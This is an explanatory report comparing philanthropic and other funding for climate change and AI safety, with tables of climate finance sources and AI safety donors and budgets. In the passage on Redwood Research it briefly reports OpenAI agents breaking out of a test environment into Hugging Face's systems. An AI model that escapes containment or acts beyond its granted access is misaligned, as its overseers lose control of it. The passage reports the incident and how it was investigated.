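# What Philanthropy Pays For in Climate Change and in AI Safety, and Whether the Two Can Be Compared

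## What does it mean to say that climate gets twenty times more than AI safety?

Climate philanthropy is money that foundations and individuals give to limit global warming or help people cope with it. Most of it goes to mitigation, which means cutting greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air. AI safety philanthropy is money given to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It pays for technical research, tests of AI models, security and policy work. Climate philanthropy is much larger, and people who advise donors have compared the two to show how much funding AI safety lacks.

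The figure of twenty comes from *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which Coefficient Giving published in October 2025 under its old name, Open Philanthropy. Most of the grantmaker's money comes from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. It estimated that donors gave about $9 billion to $15 billion for climate mitigation in 2023, the latest year with data at the time, or about 20 times what donors gave to AI safety and security in 2024.

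### The sum behind the claim

The claim implies that donors gave AI safety and security between $450 million and $750 million in 2024, which is the climate range of $9 billion to $15 billion divided by 20. Coefficient Giving does not publish that total in its appeal, or a breakdown by donor or grant. Its staff may well have had a single figure in mind. If that figure was $600 million, climate received 20 times as much at the middle of its range ($12 billion), 15 times as much at the low end and 25 times as much at the high end.

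The climate figure is easier to trace. Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues (2024), in *Funding trends 2024*, estimated for the ClimateWorks Foundation that donors worldwide gave $9.3 billion to $15.8 billion to mitigation in 2023. Of this, $4.8 billion came from foundations, a total based on public records and the grant data of more than 90 climate foundations. The rest, roughly $5 billion to $11 billion, came from individuals, whose giving nobody has counted. Two firms, Barton Consulting and Wealth-X, estimated individual giving at about $10.5 billion, excluding the very largest gifts. After its own checks, ClimateWorks settled on a range with that value near the top. Nearly all the uncertainty in the climate figure is therefore about individual giving. Comparing the foundation total alone with $600 million for AI safety gives a multiple of 8.

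The comparison also depends on what each total covers and when. The climate figure leaves out adaptation, for which foundations gave at least $600 million in 2023, about as much as the implied total for AI safety. The two figures are a year apart, and climate mitigation giving grew by about 20% between 2022 and 2023, so matching the years might have widened the gap a little. The AI figure has become outdated faster. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of grantmakers on the forum LessWrong, donations will be far higher in 2026 than in 2025, and Coefficient Giving will more than double its own.

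### What Coefficient Giving argues from it

The comparison with climate takes up two sentences of a longer case for new donors, and most of that case doesn't depend on it. Good Ventures doesn't want to fund some promising projects, and Coefficient Giving gives the example of conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. Policy groups also need a variety of backers because their influence depends partly on who pays for them. A group working on European policy, for instance, benefits from having European funders. Many grantees want less than half of their budget to come from any one source, so a dollar from a new donor can allow Good Ventures to give roughly another dollar. Finally, when one funder dominates a field, its mistakes affect the whole field. Coefficient Giving concedes that it was slow to act on the rising returns to technical safety research.

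The climate figure supports a different point, that AI safety as a whole gets too little money for the size of the risks, and that extra money for projects already proposed would still achieve a great deal. The ratio alone cannot show this, because the argument also depends on how large the danger is compared with climate change and how much money can do about it. As evidence of danger, Coefficient Giving cites a survey of experts and skilled forecasters, who estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if an AI system matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests. It gives no estimate of climate damage for comparison.

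Coefficient Giving also states that it can typically point outside donors to opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety, meaning the last and least productive ones Good Ventures would make. This multiple compares AI safety grants with other AI safety grants, so it has no bearing on whether a dollar does more there than in climate, though readers could easily confuse it with the figure of twenty. Coefficient Giving gives no calculation for the multiple. The organisation is inviting people to give at least $250,000 a year, so it has some reason to present its field as short of money, though it may still be right.

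### Giving, all money, and a mixture of the two

Coefficient Giving's claim compares donations to climate with donations to AI safety, and excludes money from governments, companies and households. The ratio is a reasonable way to describe how donors as a group divide their attention between the two causes.

Other comparisons count spending from all sources. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a career-advice nonprofit, puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion and spending against factory farming at under $100 million. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* reports that cancer causes about eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times the research funding, over $80 billion a year against $800 million. A comparison of this kind for climate and AI safety would set climate finance,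 on the order of $2 trillion a year, against everything that donors, governments and AI companies spend on safety.

A mixed comparison counts all money on one side and only donations on the other. One argument that AI safety is neglected relies on the claim that climate gets around 10,000 times more, based on around $500 billion a year in climate-related financing and $140 million in Open Philanthropy grants on AI risk over all time. Dividing those figures gives about 3,600, but the first is a yearly amount and the second is a running total. Converting the $140 million to about $50 million a year gives the 10,000. The larger problem is that the $500 billion includes money from investors who expect a profit, while the $140 million leaves out every other donor, government and company that paid for work on AI safety. The ratio is therefore not useful to a donor, even if both figures are accurate.

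Different kinds of funding are easy to confuse. Coefficient Giving notes in *Strategic Cause Selection* that lead poisoning received only $10 million to $15 million a year in philanthropic funding before 2024, and that malaria and tuberculosis, with similar health burdens, received a hundred times more. It does not specify whether the larger figure includes only money from donors.

A field's total can also hide neglected areas within it. 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones, so that "combating malaria" beats "global health", and that a motivated person could change the result by defining the problem differently. Linda Linsefors makes a related point in the title of *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (2023). Industry is a clear example within climate. Esmaeili and colleagues report that it produces more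 than a third of global greenhouse gas emissions, yet foundations gave only about $130 million in 2023 to cutting industrial emissions. That is well below the total that Coefficient Giving's claim implies for AI safety, even though climate as a whole supposedly gets twenty times more.

### Why donors care about neglectedness

Donors hope to learn from such ratios how neglected a cause is. According to *Neglectedness*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a problem is more neglected the fewer resources currently go to it. The forum is the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with each dollar or hour.

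The ratio matters because of diminishing returns. People tend to fund the best opportunities first, so later money goes to weaker ones. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the example of Malaria Consortium, a charity that sends treatments first to the places with the most malaria and the least medicine. As it raises more, it moves on to places with less malaria, where the same money saves fewer lives. 80,000 Hours thinks the relation between money and good done is probably logarithmic. If R is the money going to a problem each year, the good done is k × log R, where k stands for how big and how solvable the problem is. The next dollar then achieves k / R, so a problem with ten times the money is about ten times harder to make progress on. If k were the same for both problems and climate got twenty times more money, the next dollar would do twenty times more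 good in AI safety.

That conclusion holds only if k is the same for both problems and R is the right sum of money. The forum user sbehmer argues in *Is Neglectedness a Strong Predictor of Marginal Impact?* (2018) that diminishing returns do not guarantee that more neglected causes offer more per dollar, and that diminishing returns may be less common than people assume. Returns diminish differently in each cause, so a well-funded cause with many strong opportunities left can still offer more per dollar than a neglected one with few. 80,000 Hours itself allows that returns may rise at first in very small fields, and that neglect is a good sign only where others have stayed away for bad reasons.

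sbehmer also notes that people use "neglected" in two senses. Sometimes it means that a cause gets few resources, and sometimes that it gets fewer than it should. Coefficient Giving's appeal moves from one to the other, since the ratio to climate is a fact about amounts and "underfunded relative to the scale of the risks" is a judgement about what the amounts ought to be.

Donny Feng describes a second reason to favour neglected causes, besides diminishing returns. If an area is unlikely to attract much money from others in the future, a donor's contribution is less likely to duplicate something that would have happened anyway. This reasoning depends heavily on who the others are. Open Philanthropy used to write that it preferred causes with less attention from others, "particularly other major philanthropists", and it used the same phrase when describing the framework in the Stanford Social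 Innovation Review. Coefficient Giving's guide now lists donors, businesses and governments together. The figure of twenty fits the older emphasis better because it counts only donated money.

### Who else pays, and what the donation buys

Childhood vaccination shows what counting donors alone can miss. Twenty years ago, vaccinating more children in sub-Saharan Africa could have saved lives at roughly $300 each (in 2025 dollars), according to an estimate that 80,000 Hours cites. The cheapest programmes available now need about $3,000 to save a life. Small donors give little to vaccination, but this is not a sign of neglect, because governments, large foundations and bodies such as Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, have already funded the obvious opportunities. A field's funding mix is the shares of its money that come from donors, governments, companies and households. For vaccination,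 the mix is more informative to a donor than the size of the donations.

Donors supply under 1% of climate finance, and most of the rest comes from public and commercial sources. In AI safety, donors have long been the main source of money outside the AI companies. Donations therefore probably play different roles in the two fields.

Climate donors often try to steer how other people's money is spent. More than 20 philanthropies set up the Global Methane Hub in 2021 with an initial $223 million. Esmaeili and colleagues credit the Hub with speeding up the development of tools for enforcing methane rules, including satellites that find leaks and a system that alerts governments and companies. The donors pay for information and pressure, and the pipeline owners pay for the repairs.

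Giving to AI safety more often pays for the work itself, known as direct provision. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded about $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even when they try to get around their safeguards. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood's chief scientist then spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises with two researchers from METR, another outside evaluator, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, called building such guardrails "a really natural role for philanthropy", arguing that government will not move as fast and the companies should not regulate themselves. Coefficient Giving's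 *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* adds that firms have comparatively weak commercial reasons to invest in safety.

AI safety donors also fund think tanks that try to influence policy, and climate donors also pay directly for research and for work to secure forest land for the people who live on it. Still, the emphasis differs enough that the figure of twenty can be read in two opposite ways. Climate work receives an enormous sum from outside philanthropy, which suggests that AI safety is more neglected than the ratio implies. But the $12 billion or so of climate giving is also small beside the $2 trillion that some donors try to steer, and a well-placed dollar there might influence how many others are spent. If donations serve different purposes in the two fields, it is unclear what the ratio between the two amounts measures.

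## Who pays for climate action?

Banks, companies and households provide most of the money for climate action, and donors provide less than 1%. Climate Policy Initiative (CPI), an analysis and advisory organisation, has published a count of climate finance every year since 2011. Its *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes et al., 2026) identified $2,008 billion in 2024, counting public and private investment and spending that cuts emissions or helps people adapt to a changing climate. Mitigation, or cutting emissions, accounted for $1,907 billion of the total.

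CPI gives no separate figure for donors, but ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion to mitigation in 2024. About $6 billion of that came from foundations, according to Menon and Dooley's *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (2026).

| Source of money, 2024 | Billions of dollars | Share of CPI's total |
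|---|---|---|
| Commercial financial institutions, mainly banks | 572 | 28% |
| Households | 333 | 17% |
| Corporations | 327 | 16% |
| State-owned financial institutions | 172 | 9% |
| State-owned enterprises | 157 | 8% |
| Governments | 140 | 7% |
| National development banks | 126 | 6% |
| Multilateral development banks | 120 | 6% |
| Bilateral development banks | 34 | 2% |
| Multilateral climate funds | 3 | 0.2% |
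| Other, including philanthropies | 24 | 1% |
| **Total** | **2,008** | **100%** |
| For comparison: all donors, mitigation only (ClimateWorks) | 11.7 to 18.4 | 0.6% to 0.9% |
| For comparison: foundations alone | about 6 | 0.3% |

Development banks are public lenders. National banks lend at home, bilateral banks belong to one country and lend abroad, and multilateral banks, such as the World Bank, belong to many countries.

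Private sources supply about 62% of climate finance. The public share includes less taxpayers' money than it might seem, because CPI counts majority government-owned firms as public even if they operate commercially. Chinese institutions account for 72% of the money from state-owned firms and financial institutions. Government budgets supply only 7% directly. About 85% of all climate finance stays in the country where it was raised.

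Households spent $333 billion on climate action in 2024, including $111 billion on electric cars and $87 billion on small-scale solar panels. The rest went to things like heat pumps and efficient appliances. Their spending on electric cars alone was six to nine times what all donors gave to mitigation.

### Where donations appear in the data

The share in the table divides ClimateWorks's estimate by CPI's. ClimateWorks leaves out adaptation, so a stricter comparison would use CPI's mitigation total, which gives 0.6% to just under 1%. Adding adaptation giving to the donors' side instead would raise the share by about 0.04 of a percentage point. ClimateWorks has put that giving at $870 million, a record, as Holder reported in *Global philanthropic funding for climate adaptation more than doubles to $870m*.

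It is harder to say how much of the donated money CPI has already counted. The "other" row combines philanthropies with pension funds, insurers, private investment funds, export credit agencies and sources that CPI could not identify. Abraham and colleagues also put total private money at about $1,245 billion. Subtracting what banks, companies and households provide leaves roughly $13 billion for philanthropies and all other private sources combined. That is barely more than ClimateWorks' lowest estimate for donors alone, so CPI almost certainly misses much of what donors give.

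The tracking rules help explain why. The methodology for the edition before Climate Policy Initiative's (CPI) *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* (2025) introduced a category for "third-sector organizations", which includes philanthropies, charities and advocacy groups. But CPI mainly follows money into physical projects. It can count support for policy work and capacity-building, but a foundation's grant to a campaign group is much harder to trace than a loan for a wind farm. Money that passes through a climate fund appears under the fund's name. The Adaptation Fund, for example, has long accepted private donations, and CPI would list the projects they pay for under multilateral climate funds. Gifts from individuals are even less visible. CPI's household category includes very rich people and the offices that invest for them, but nearly all of its $333 billion is spending on things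 like cars and solar panels.

The same data, broken down by financial instrument, includes $134 billion in grants. CPI defines a grant as any transfer that the recipient doesn't have to repay, including government aid and public funding for projects. Most of this money must come from governments, since the total is at least seven times what ClimateWorks estimates all philanthropic donors gave. Philanthropic donors supply around a tenth of grants, compared with 1% of climate finance as a whole.

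Individual giving is the weak point in ClimateWorks' 2024 figure, as it was in 2023. Subtracting $6 billion for foundations leaves about $5.7 billion to $12.4 billion from individuals. Very large gifts alone totaled between $215 million and $1.9 billion in 2023, according to market research that Esmaeili and colleagues cite, so a few billionaires' decisions could noticeably shift the total in any one year.

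The two organisations also record money at different times. ClimateWorks counts payments where it knows them, so a $50 million gift paid over ten years adds $5 million a year. CPI counts commitments, so the full value of a loan agreed in 2024 can go into the 2024 total even if the borrower draws on it for years.

These mismatches make little difference to donors' share of the total. The share would be 0.58% to 0.92% if CPI had already counted every donated dollar, and 0.58% to 0.91% if it had counted none and the donations had to be added to the total. Uncertainty about individual giving affects the share far more than the overlap does, but neither takes it above 1%.

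### What the $2 trillion measures

A larger difficulty is that CPI's total includes the full cost of each low-carbon purchase, not just the extra amount spent because of climate change. If an electric car costs $40,000 and the buyer would otherwise have bought a petrol car for $35,000, CPI adds $40,000 to climate finance, although the buyer spent only $5,000 more. Similarly, CPI counts the whole cost of building a solar farm, though a country that needed the electricity would otherwise have paid for another kind of power station.

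The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, counts only the extra cost of efficient vehicles. Abraham and colleagues compare CPI's 2024 figure for transport, $492 billion, with the IEA's, $312 billion. The difference in how the two count cars explains only part of the $180 billion gap, because CPI also includes rail, public transport and waterways.

The overall totals are close, at $2,008 billion for CPI and $2,031 billion for the IEA excluding fossil fuels, but this is mostly a coincidence because the two organisations count different things. The IEA includes $388 billion for electricity grids, while CPI includes $1 billion because it counts only power lines that connect solely to renewable energy. The IEA also includes $72 billion for nuclear and other clean power that CPI leaves out, and CPI includes adaptation, which the IEA doesn't track.

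CPI also counts loans at full value, so a bank that lends $100 million to a wind farm adds as much to its total for climate finance as a government that gives $100 million away. CPI's categories of debt add up to about $1,055 billion, more than half of the total, and lenders expect to be repaid with interest.

The table lists whoever puts up the money first, but someone else may bear the cost in the end. For example, some governments offer feed-in tariffs, which guarantee the owner of a solar farm a set price for its electricity. Climate Policy Initiative sensibly leaves these payments out because they reimburse the cost of building the farm, and counting both would record the same money twice. The table therefore lists the investment under the company or bank that made it, although taxpayers or electricity customers may later repay it.

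CPI's data don't show how much of the $2 trillion people would have spent anyway. CPI lacks reliable data on individual deals, so it does not separate private money that public support drew in from private money that would have come regardless.

The second kind, spending that would happen anyway, may well be large. The cost of electricity from solar panels fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024, and most new large renewable projects are now cheaper than new fossil fuel ones, so a company may build one without considering the climate. Nearly 95% of mitigation finance goes to energy, transport and buildings, where many of the technologies are mature. However, early subsidies and investment helped to make renewables cheap, and tax breaks still influence what households buy. Spending that would happen anyway today may exist only because of what governments did fifteen years ago.

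The figures are also less exact than a sum like $2,008 billion suggests. Nobody observes most household purchases directly, so CPI often models them, according to Climate Policy Initiative's *The Methodology behind the Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025 Webinar Presentation* (2025). Where CPI lacks financial data on an energy project, it multiplies the project's size in megawatts by a typical cost per megawatt for that technology and country.

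Better data can change the totals considerably. In the 2026 edition, CPI raised its figure for 2019 from $900 billion to $1,000 billion and lowered its figure for 2023 from $1,903 billion to $1,891 billion. The 2019 revision is more than five times the highest estimate of what donors gave in 2024. Adding CPI's provisional estimates for power grids, metro systems and household spending on adaptation would raise the 2024 total to about $2,250 billion.

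Even if CPI's total were only half as large, donors would supply between 1.2% and 1.8% of it, so the estimate of their share, roughly one dollar in a hundred or somewhat less, is reliable as an order of magnitude. The $2 trillion is a fair measure of the money flowing into low-carbon and climate-related projects, but not of the world's effort on climate change, because it includes loans that borrowers will repay and cars that people needed anyway.

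### How the mix is changing

Climate finance is still growing, but more slowly. It rose by 30% in 2021, 22% in 2022, 16% in 2023 and 6% in 2024. Abraham and colleagues estimate that it rose by about 2.5% in 2025, to $2.06 trillion. They had complete 2025 data from only 5 of their 22 datasets, and those five accounted for 22% of climate finance between 2019 and 2024. For the rest they relied on partial data, outside growth estimates and projections, so the 2025 figure is provisional.

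Much of the slowdown comes from China, where investment in large solar farms and onshore wind fell while new rules on renewable power prices made returns uncertain. Electric cars accounted for most of the remaining growth. Part of the slowdown may reflect falling prices, since a country can install more solar panels than the year before while spending less. But CPI's lowest estimate of what mitigation will require is $6.2 trillion a year by 2035, about three times the current level, and growth of 2% or 3% a year is far too slow to reach that.

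Public money for climate action that crosses borders fell by 6% in 2024, from about $210 billion to $198 billion, after rising by 20% the year before. Abraham and colleagues blame tight budgets and higher interest rates in the countries that provide it, and they expect the decline to last. A narrower measure from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counts only public money from developed to developing countries. It fell from $109.9 billion to $106.2 billion in 2024, the first drop on record, according to *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand on International Public Climate Finance?* (2026) by NRDC, an American environmental group. NRDC also reports that total development aid fell by 23.3% in 2025 and that Britain halved its pledge of about $2 billion to the Green Climate Fund, the UN's largest climate fund.

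Some measures of climate finance have risen. Multilateral development banks increased their climate finance for low- and middle-income countries by 21% in 2025, to a record $103 billion. The OECD's total for 2024 also rose slightly once it included the private investment that public money had attracted.

Donors have increased their climate giving while government aid has fallen. Foundations gave 30% more to mitigation in 2024 than in 2023, and Menon and Dooley report early signs that climate giving held steady or grew again in 2025. Comparing the two latest ClimateWorks reports suggests that donors' share of climate finance rose from 0.5–0.8% in 2023 to 0.6–0.9% in 2024. These ranges overlap so much that the increase in share could be due to imprecise estimates, though the growth in foundation giving is well documented.

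Even so, donors can't make up for what governments withdraw. Cross-border public finance fell by about $12 billion in 2024, roughly as much as ClimateWorks' low estimate of all donor giving to mitigation that year. Foundations increased their giving by a little over $1 billion, about a tenth of the drop.

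## Who pays for AI safety?

Donors provide most of the known funding for AI safety. They gave about half a billion dollars in 2025 and expect to give well over a billion in 2026. Government budgets with known figures come to roughly a sixth to a quarter of what donors gave in 2025. AI companies may spend more than donors and governments combined, but they publish no comparable budgets, so the donors' share of the total is unknown.

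The donor figures below come from the November 2026 edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which Manifund, a website where people fund projects in public, compiles from grant databases, job adverts and private messages. The table also uses the yearly budget that the UK's AI Security Institute gives on its website. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the budget of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office that tests AI models. The total for all of NIST's AI work comes from a letter to Congress by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group. Sums in pounds use the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, where £120 million is $161 million.

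| Source of money | 2025, $ millions | 2026, $ millions (mostly expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| Six smaller funders | 32 | 93 |
| **All donors listed** | **566** | **1,852** |
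| UK AI Security Institute | about 89 | about 89, plus part of a further 161 |
| CAISI | 10 | 10 to 11 |
| Other AI work at NIST | no figure | about 45 |
| AI companies' own safety work | unknown | unknown |

Longview advises wealthy donors, and Macroscopic and Astralis are European grantmakers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, lets several donors share one group of evaluators. The smaller funders are the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Schmidt Sciences, BlueDot Impact, the GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund.

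Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 forecast. A field that depends on so few donors can lose funding suddenly, as it did in 2022. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, estimates that the FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund went bankrupt that November, and many recipients of later grants had to return the money.

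### How solid the donor total is

Some money appears in the table twice. In 2025, Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The Tactical Opportunities Fund gives partly through Manifund. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder, is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and about $5 million of Lightcone's first round. Even if all of these sums are counted twice, the overlap for 2026 is less than $50 million, or under 3% of the total. Longview may also send some of its clients' money to other funders in the table, which would add to the overlap.

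The forecasts for 2026 are a bigger source of error. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, and Manifund based its $250 million estimate on that statement. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page that it has since removed. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit, and it also covers causes such as animal welfare. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Longview and Macroscopic, the 2026 total would be about $1.3 billion, still more than double the 2025 total.

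Smaller entries are uncertain too. The bulletin lists $40 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2026, based on private communications, while Manifund's own database, Trace, lists $25 million. According to *Announcing Trace*, Manifund built the database because existing lists of AI safety grants were too incomplete, and chose to include rough estimates where funders don't report. Manifund warns on the Trace website that AI assigned most of the cause labels on grants and that some may be wrong.

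Funders also record multi-year grants differently. Coefficient Giving counts the full grant in the year it commits the money. In 2026 it approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Those two grants add about $138 million to its 2026 total but only about $58 million a year to what the recipients can spend. The GTR fund's founder promised €50 million over three to seven years, but the bulletin counts only one year's share, about $10 million.

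Coefficient Giving's own figures differ from the bulletin's. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Fieldbuilding means training people and helping new organisations start. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

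Manifund's $409 million for 2025 combines two of Coefficient Giving's public funds, $324 million for AI and $85 million for global catastrophic risks more generally. Some of the $85 million may have gone to risks other than AI. But the $351 million may be too low, since its description doesn't mention grants for AI policy. Using it instead of the $409 million would reduce the 2025 total for all donors to $508 million.

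The public database is also incomplete for the current year. By mid-October it listed about $287 million from the same two funds for 2026, less than a third of the expected total. It did not yet include $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that works on making AI systems do what people intend, or the latest grant to Redwood.

The same sources give a much lower total for 2024 than Coefficient Giving's comparison with climate implies. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million that year and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $41 million. Longview directed at most about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave small grants to researchers, added $5 million to $6 million. Together that is about $245 million, while the comparison implies $450 million to $750 million. Policy grants, smaller funders and uncounted gifts from individuals might explain part of the difference,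 but they would have to add at least $200 million, so the implied total looks too high.

### What governments spend

The AI Security Institute, a research body inside Britain's science and technology department, tests leading AI models before companies release them and studies ways to make them safer. Its budget of £66 million a year (about $89 million) supports more than 100 technical staff, along with policy and operations teams. The Institute also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing, so it can use more resources than its budget shows.

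In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for the Institute, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the government spread this evenly over three years, for example, the Institute's budget would rise from £66 million to £106 million a year.

The £120 million was part of a larger package, and the British total depends on how much of that package counts as AI safety. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade body techUK, puts the money for AI security at more than £415 million. That includes £165 million for AI and biosecurity, and £130 million for a national cyber shield and a centre that looks for weaknesses in computer systems. Much of this money will pay for using AI against hackers and diseases. AFP reports that a new £100 million laboratory will use AI to detect and track biological threats. Professional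 Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists a project closer to AI safety, a £40 million unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue. Counting the whole £415 million would bring the British total to about $557 million, almost as much as donors gave in 2025. The AI Security Institute's £120 million is $161 million of that.

The American centre is far smaller. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). Gates and Szakal put its budget at $11 million and report that the administration requested $28 million for fiscal 2027, despite also seeking to cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million. The centre's $10 million is part of the $55 million that Congress gave NIST for AI research and measurement.

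Some of this money is for purposes other than safety. The $28 million request covers tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats, but also the "global adoption of American AI" and studies of Chinese models. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a centre that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The government has recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

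Congress had not settled the centre's 2027 budget by mid-November 2026. The Senate's appropriations committee released its last five spending bills only on 16 November, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). In June a House committee approved a separate bill that would give the centre $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because he thought it was too early to know what the centre would need. In late November *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, described a Republican AI bill, which Obernolte co-wrote, that would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Even if that bill passes, Congress would normally have to provide the money in a separate spending bill.

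Other public money is harder to put into yearly figures. AI Forge, a joint programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, funds university research on understanding and controlling AI systems, with about $1.5 million per project for one year. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history based on a database of events up to June 2026, lists multi-year totals of $74 million from Britain's high-risk research agency ARIA, $36.5 million from Canada and $19.7 million from Australia.

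Counting all three sums in a single year, along with the AI Security Institute's budget and NIST's $55 million, would give about $274 million. This total is deliberately generous, but it is only about half of what donors gave in 2025. It excludes the European Union and Asian governments, whose budgets are difficult to compare. They would have to spend $230 million to $290 million a year on AI safety to close the gap.

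### What companies spend

AI companies employ many safety researchers but don't report the cost using any common definition. McAleese estimated it from staff numbers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and a smaller company, Conjecture. He guessed the size of each safety team, putting Anthropic's at 10 to 40 of its 164 employees. He then roughly doubled the typical salary to cover taxes, offices, computing and other costs, because the tax returns of two nonprofits showed total spending of 1.6 and 3.3 times the wage bill. He estimated that the four companies together spent $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

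McAleese's estimate is now badly out of date because its staff numbers come from about 2023. By the same method, 100 safety researchers at $600,000 each would cost $60 million, more than the top of the range for all four companies. The AI Security Institute alone has that many technical staff, so a large AI company could easily have more.

McAleese thought his figure was probably too low even at the time, because companies such as OpenAI spend much more on computing than nonprofits do. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing over four years to a team working on how to control highly capable AI, but it disbanded the team ten months later. Keeping the promise would almost certainly have cost more than all the salaries in McAleese's estimate.

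Better data on staff and computing would help, but would not settle what counts as safety. Much safety work also makes the product better. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers use the ratings to train it. McAleese lists it among the companies' contributions to AI safety, but it also helps make chatbots useful enough to sell. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 research papers on the method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, as it became standard practice.

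Security spending is also hard to classify because it serves both safety and commercial purposes. Protecting a model from thieves reduces the risk that criminals will misuse it, and also protects the company's most valuable property. A filter that blocks requests for help with hacking may prevent harm, but the company also needs it to avoid lawsuits and keep its customers. An AI company could therefore report an enormous sum or a very small one, depending on whether it counted everything with a safety benefit or only research with no commercial use. Electric cars pose the same problem for counts of climate finance.

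Companies' gifts to outsiders are easier to see. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a safety fund of just over $10 million in 2023 and distributed most of it in 2024 and 2025. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, promised $5 million in September 2026. A month later Nvidia promised British researchers computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, to study the safety and security of AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic are offering Britain's biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits and access to their models. Gifts of their own products probably cost the companies less than the stated value.

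Investors also fund AI safety. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts about $268 million of venture capital in start-ups that work on it, for example by testing models or studying how they work internally. The investors expect a return, so this money is closer to a bank's loan for a wind farm than to a grant.

### Have donors been the main funder outside the companies?

The early record supports the claim that they have, although its figures are rough. McAleese cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, Open Philanthropy alone put $43 million into technical safety that year, but $30 million of this was a single grant to OpenAI. The total for 2017 therefore depends mainly on whether a general grant to an AI developer counts as safety funding. For 2019, 80,000 Hours estimated that the effective altruism movement spent about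 $40 million. The philosopher Toby Ord put spending on AI risk at $10 million to $50 million in 2020.

In 2023 the three main donors in McAleese's survey gave about $80 million. He estimated that universities contributed $11 million from other sources, including $10 million from a National Science Foundation programme. His estimate may be too low, because universities do a lot of work on related subjects, such as making AI systems more reliable. One analysis he cites concluded that academia contributed about as much as the effective altruism movement. His own upper limit for academic work, $64 million, is below the donors' total.

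Governments also came closest to overtaking donors that year. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million for the taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute, more than the three donors gave in the whole year. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* argues that government money did overtake philanthropy around 2023. That is true if the whole British sum is counted in 2023, but the government intended to spend it over a longer period.

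The claim is hard to defend for later years because the history counts only grants that its author could list individually. Leaving out funders' yearly totals avoids double counting, but it also excludes most of the recent giving. The history records about $335 million from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, while Coefficient Giving alone committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025.

Donors' lead has since grown. Even if Britain spent its whole additional £120 million in 2026, on top of the generous government count above, governments would spend about $435 million. Donors are expected to give about three times as much, $1.3 billion, excluding the three most doubtful forecasts. Philanthropy is therefore probably the main funder outside the companies, unless the missing government budgets are very large. It is unknown whether donors spend more than the companies.

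### Money that fits more than one category

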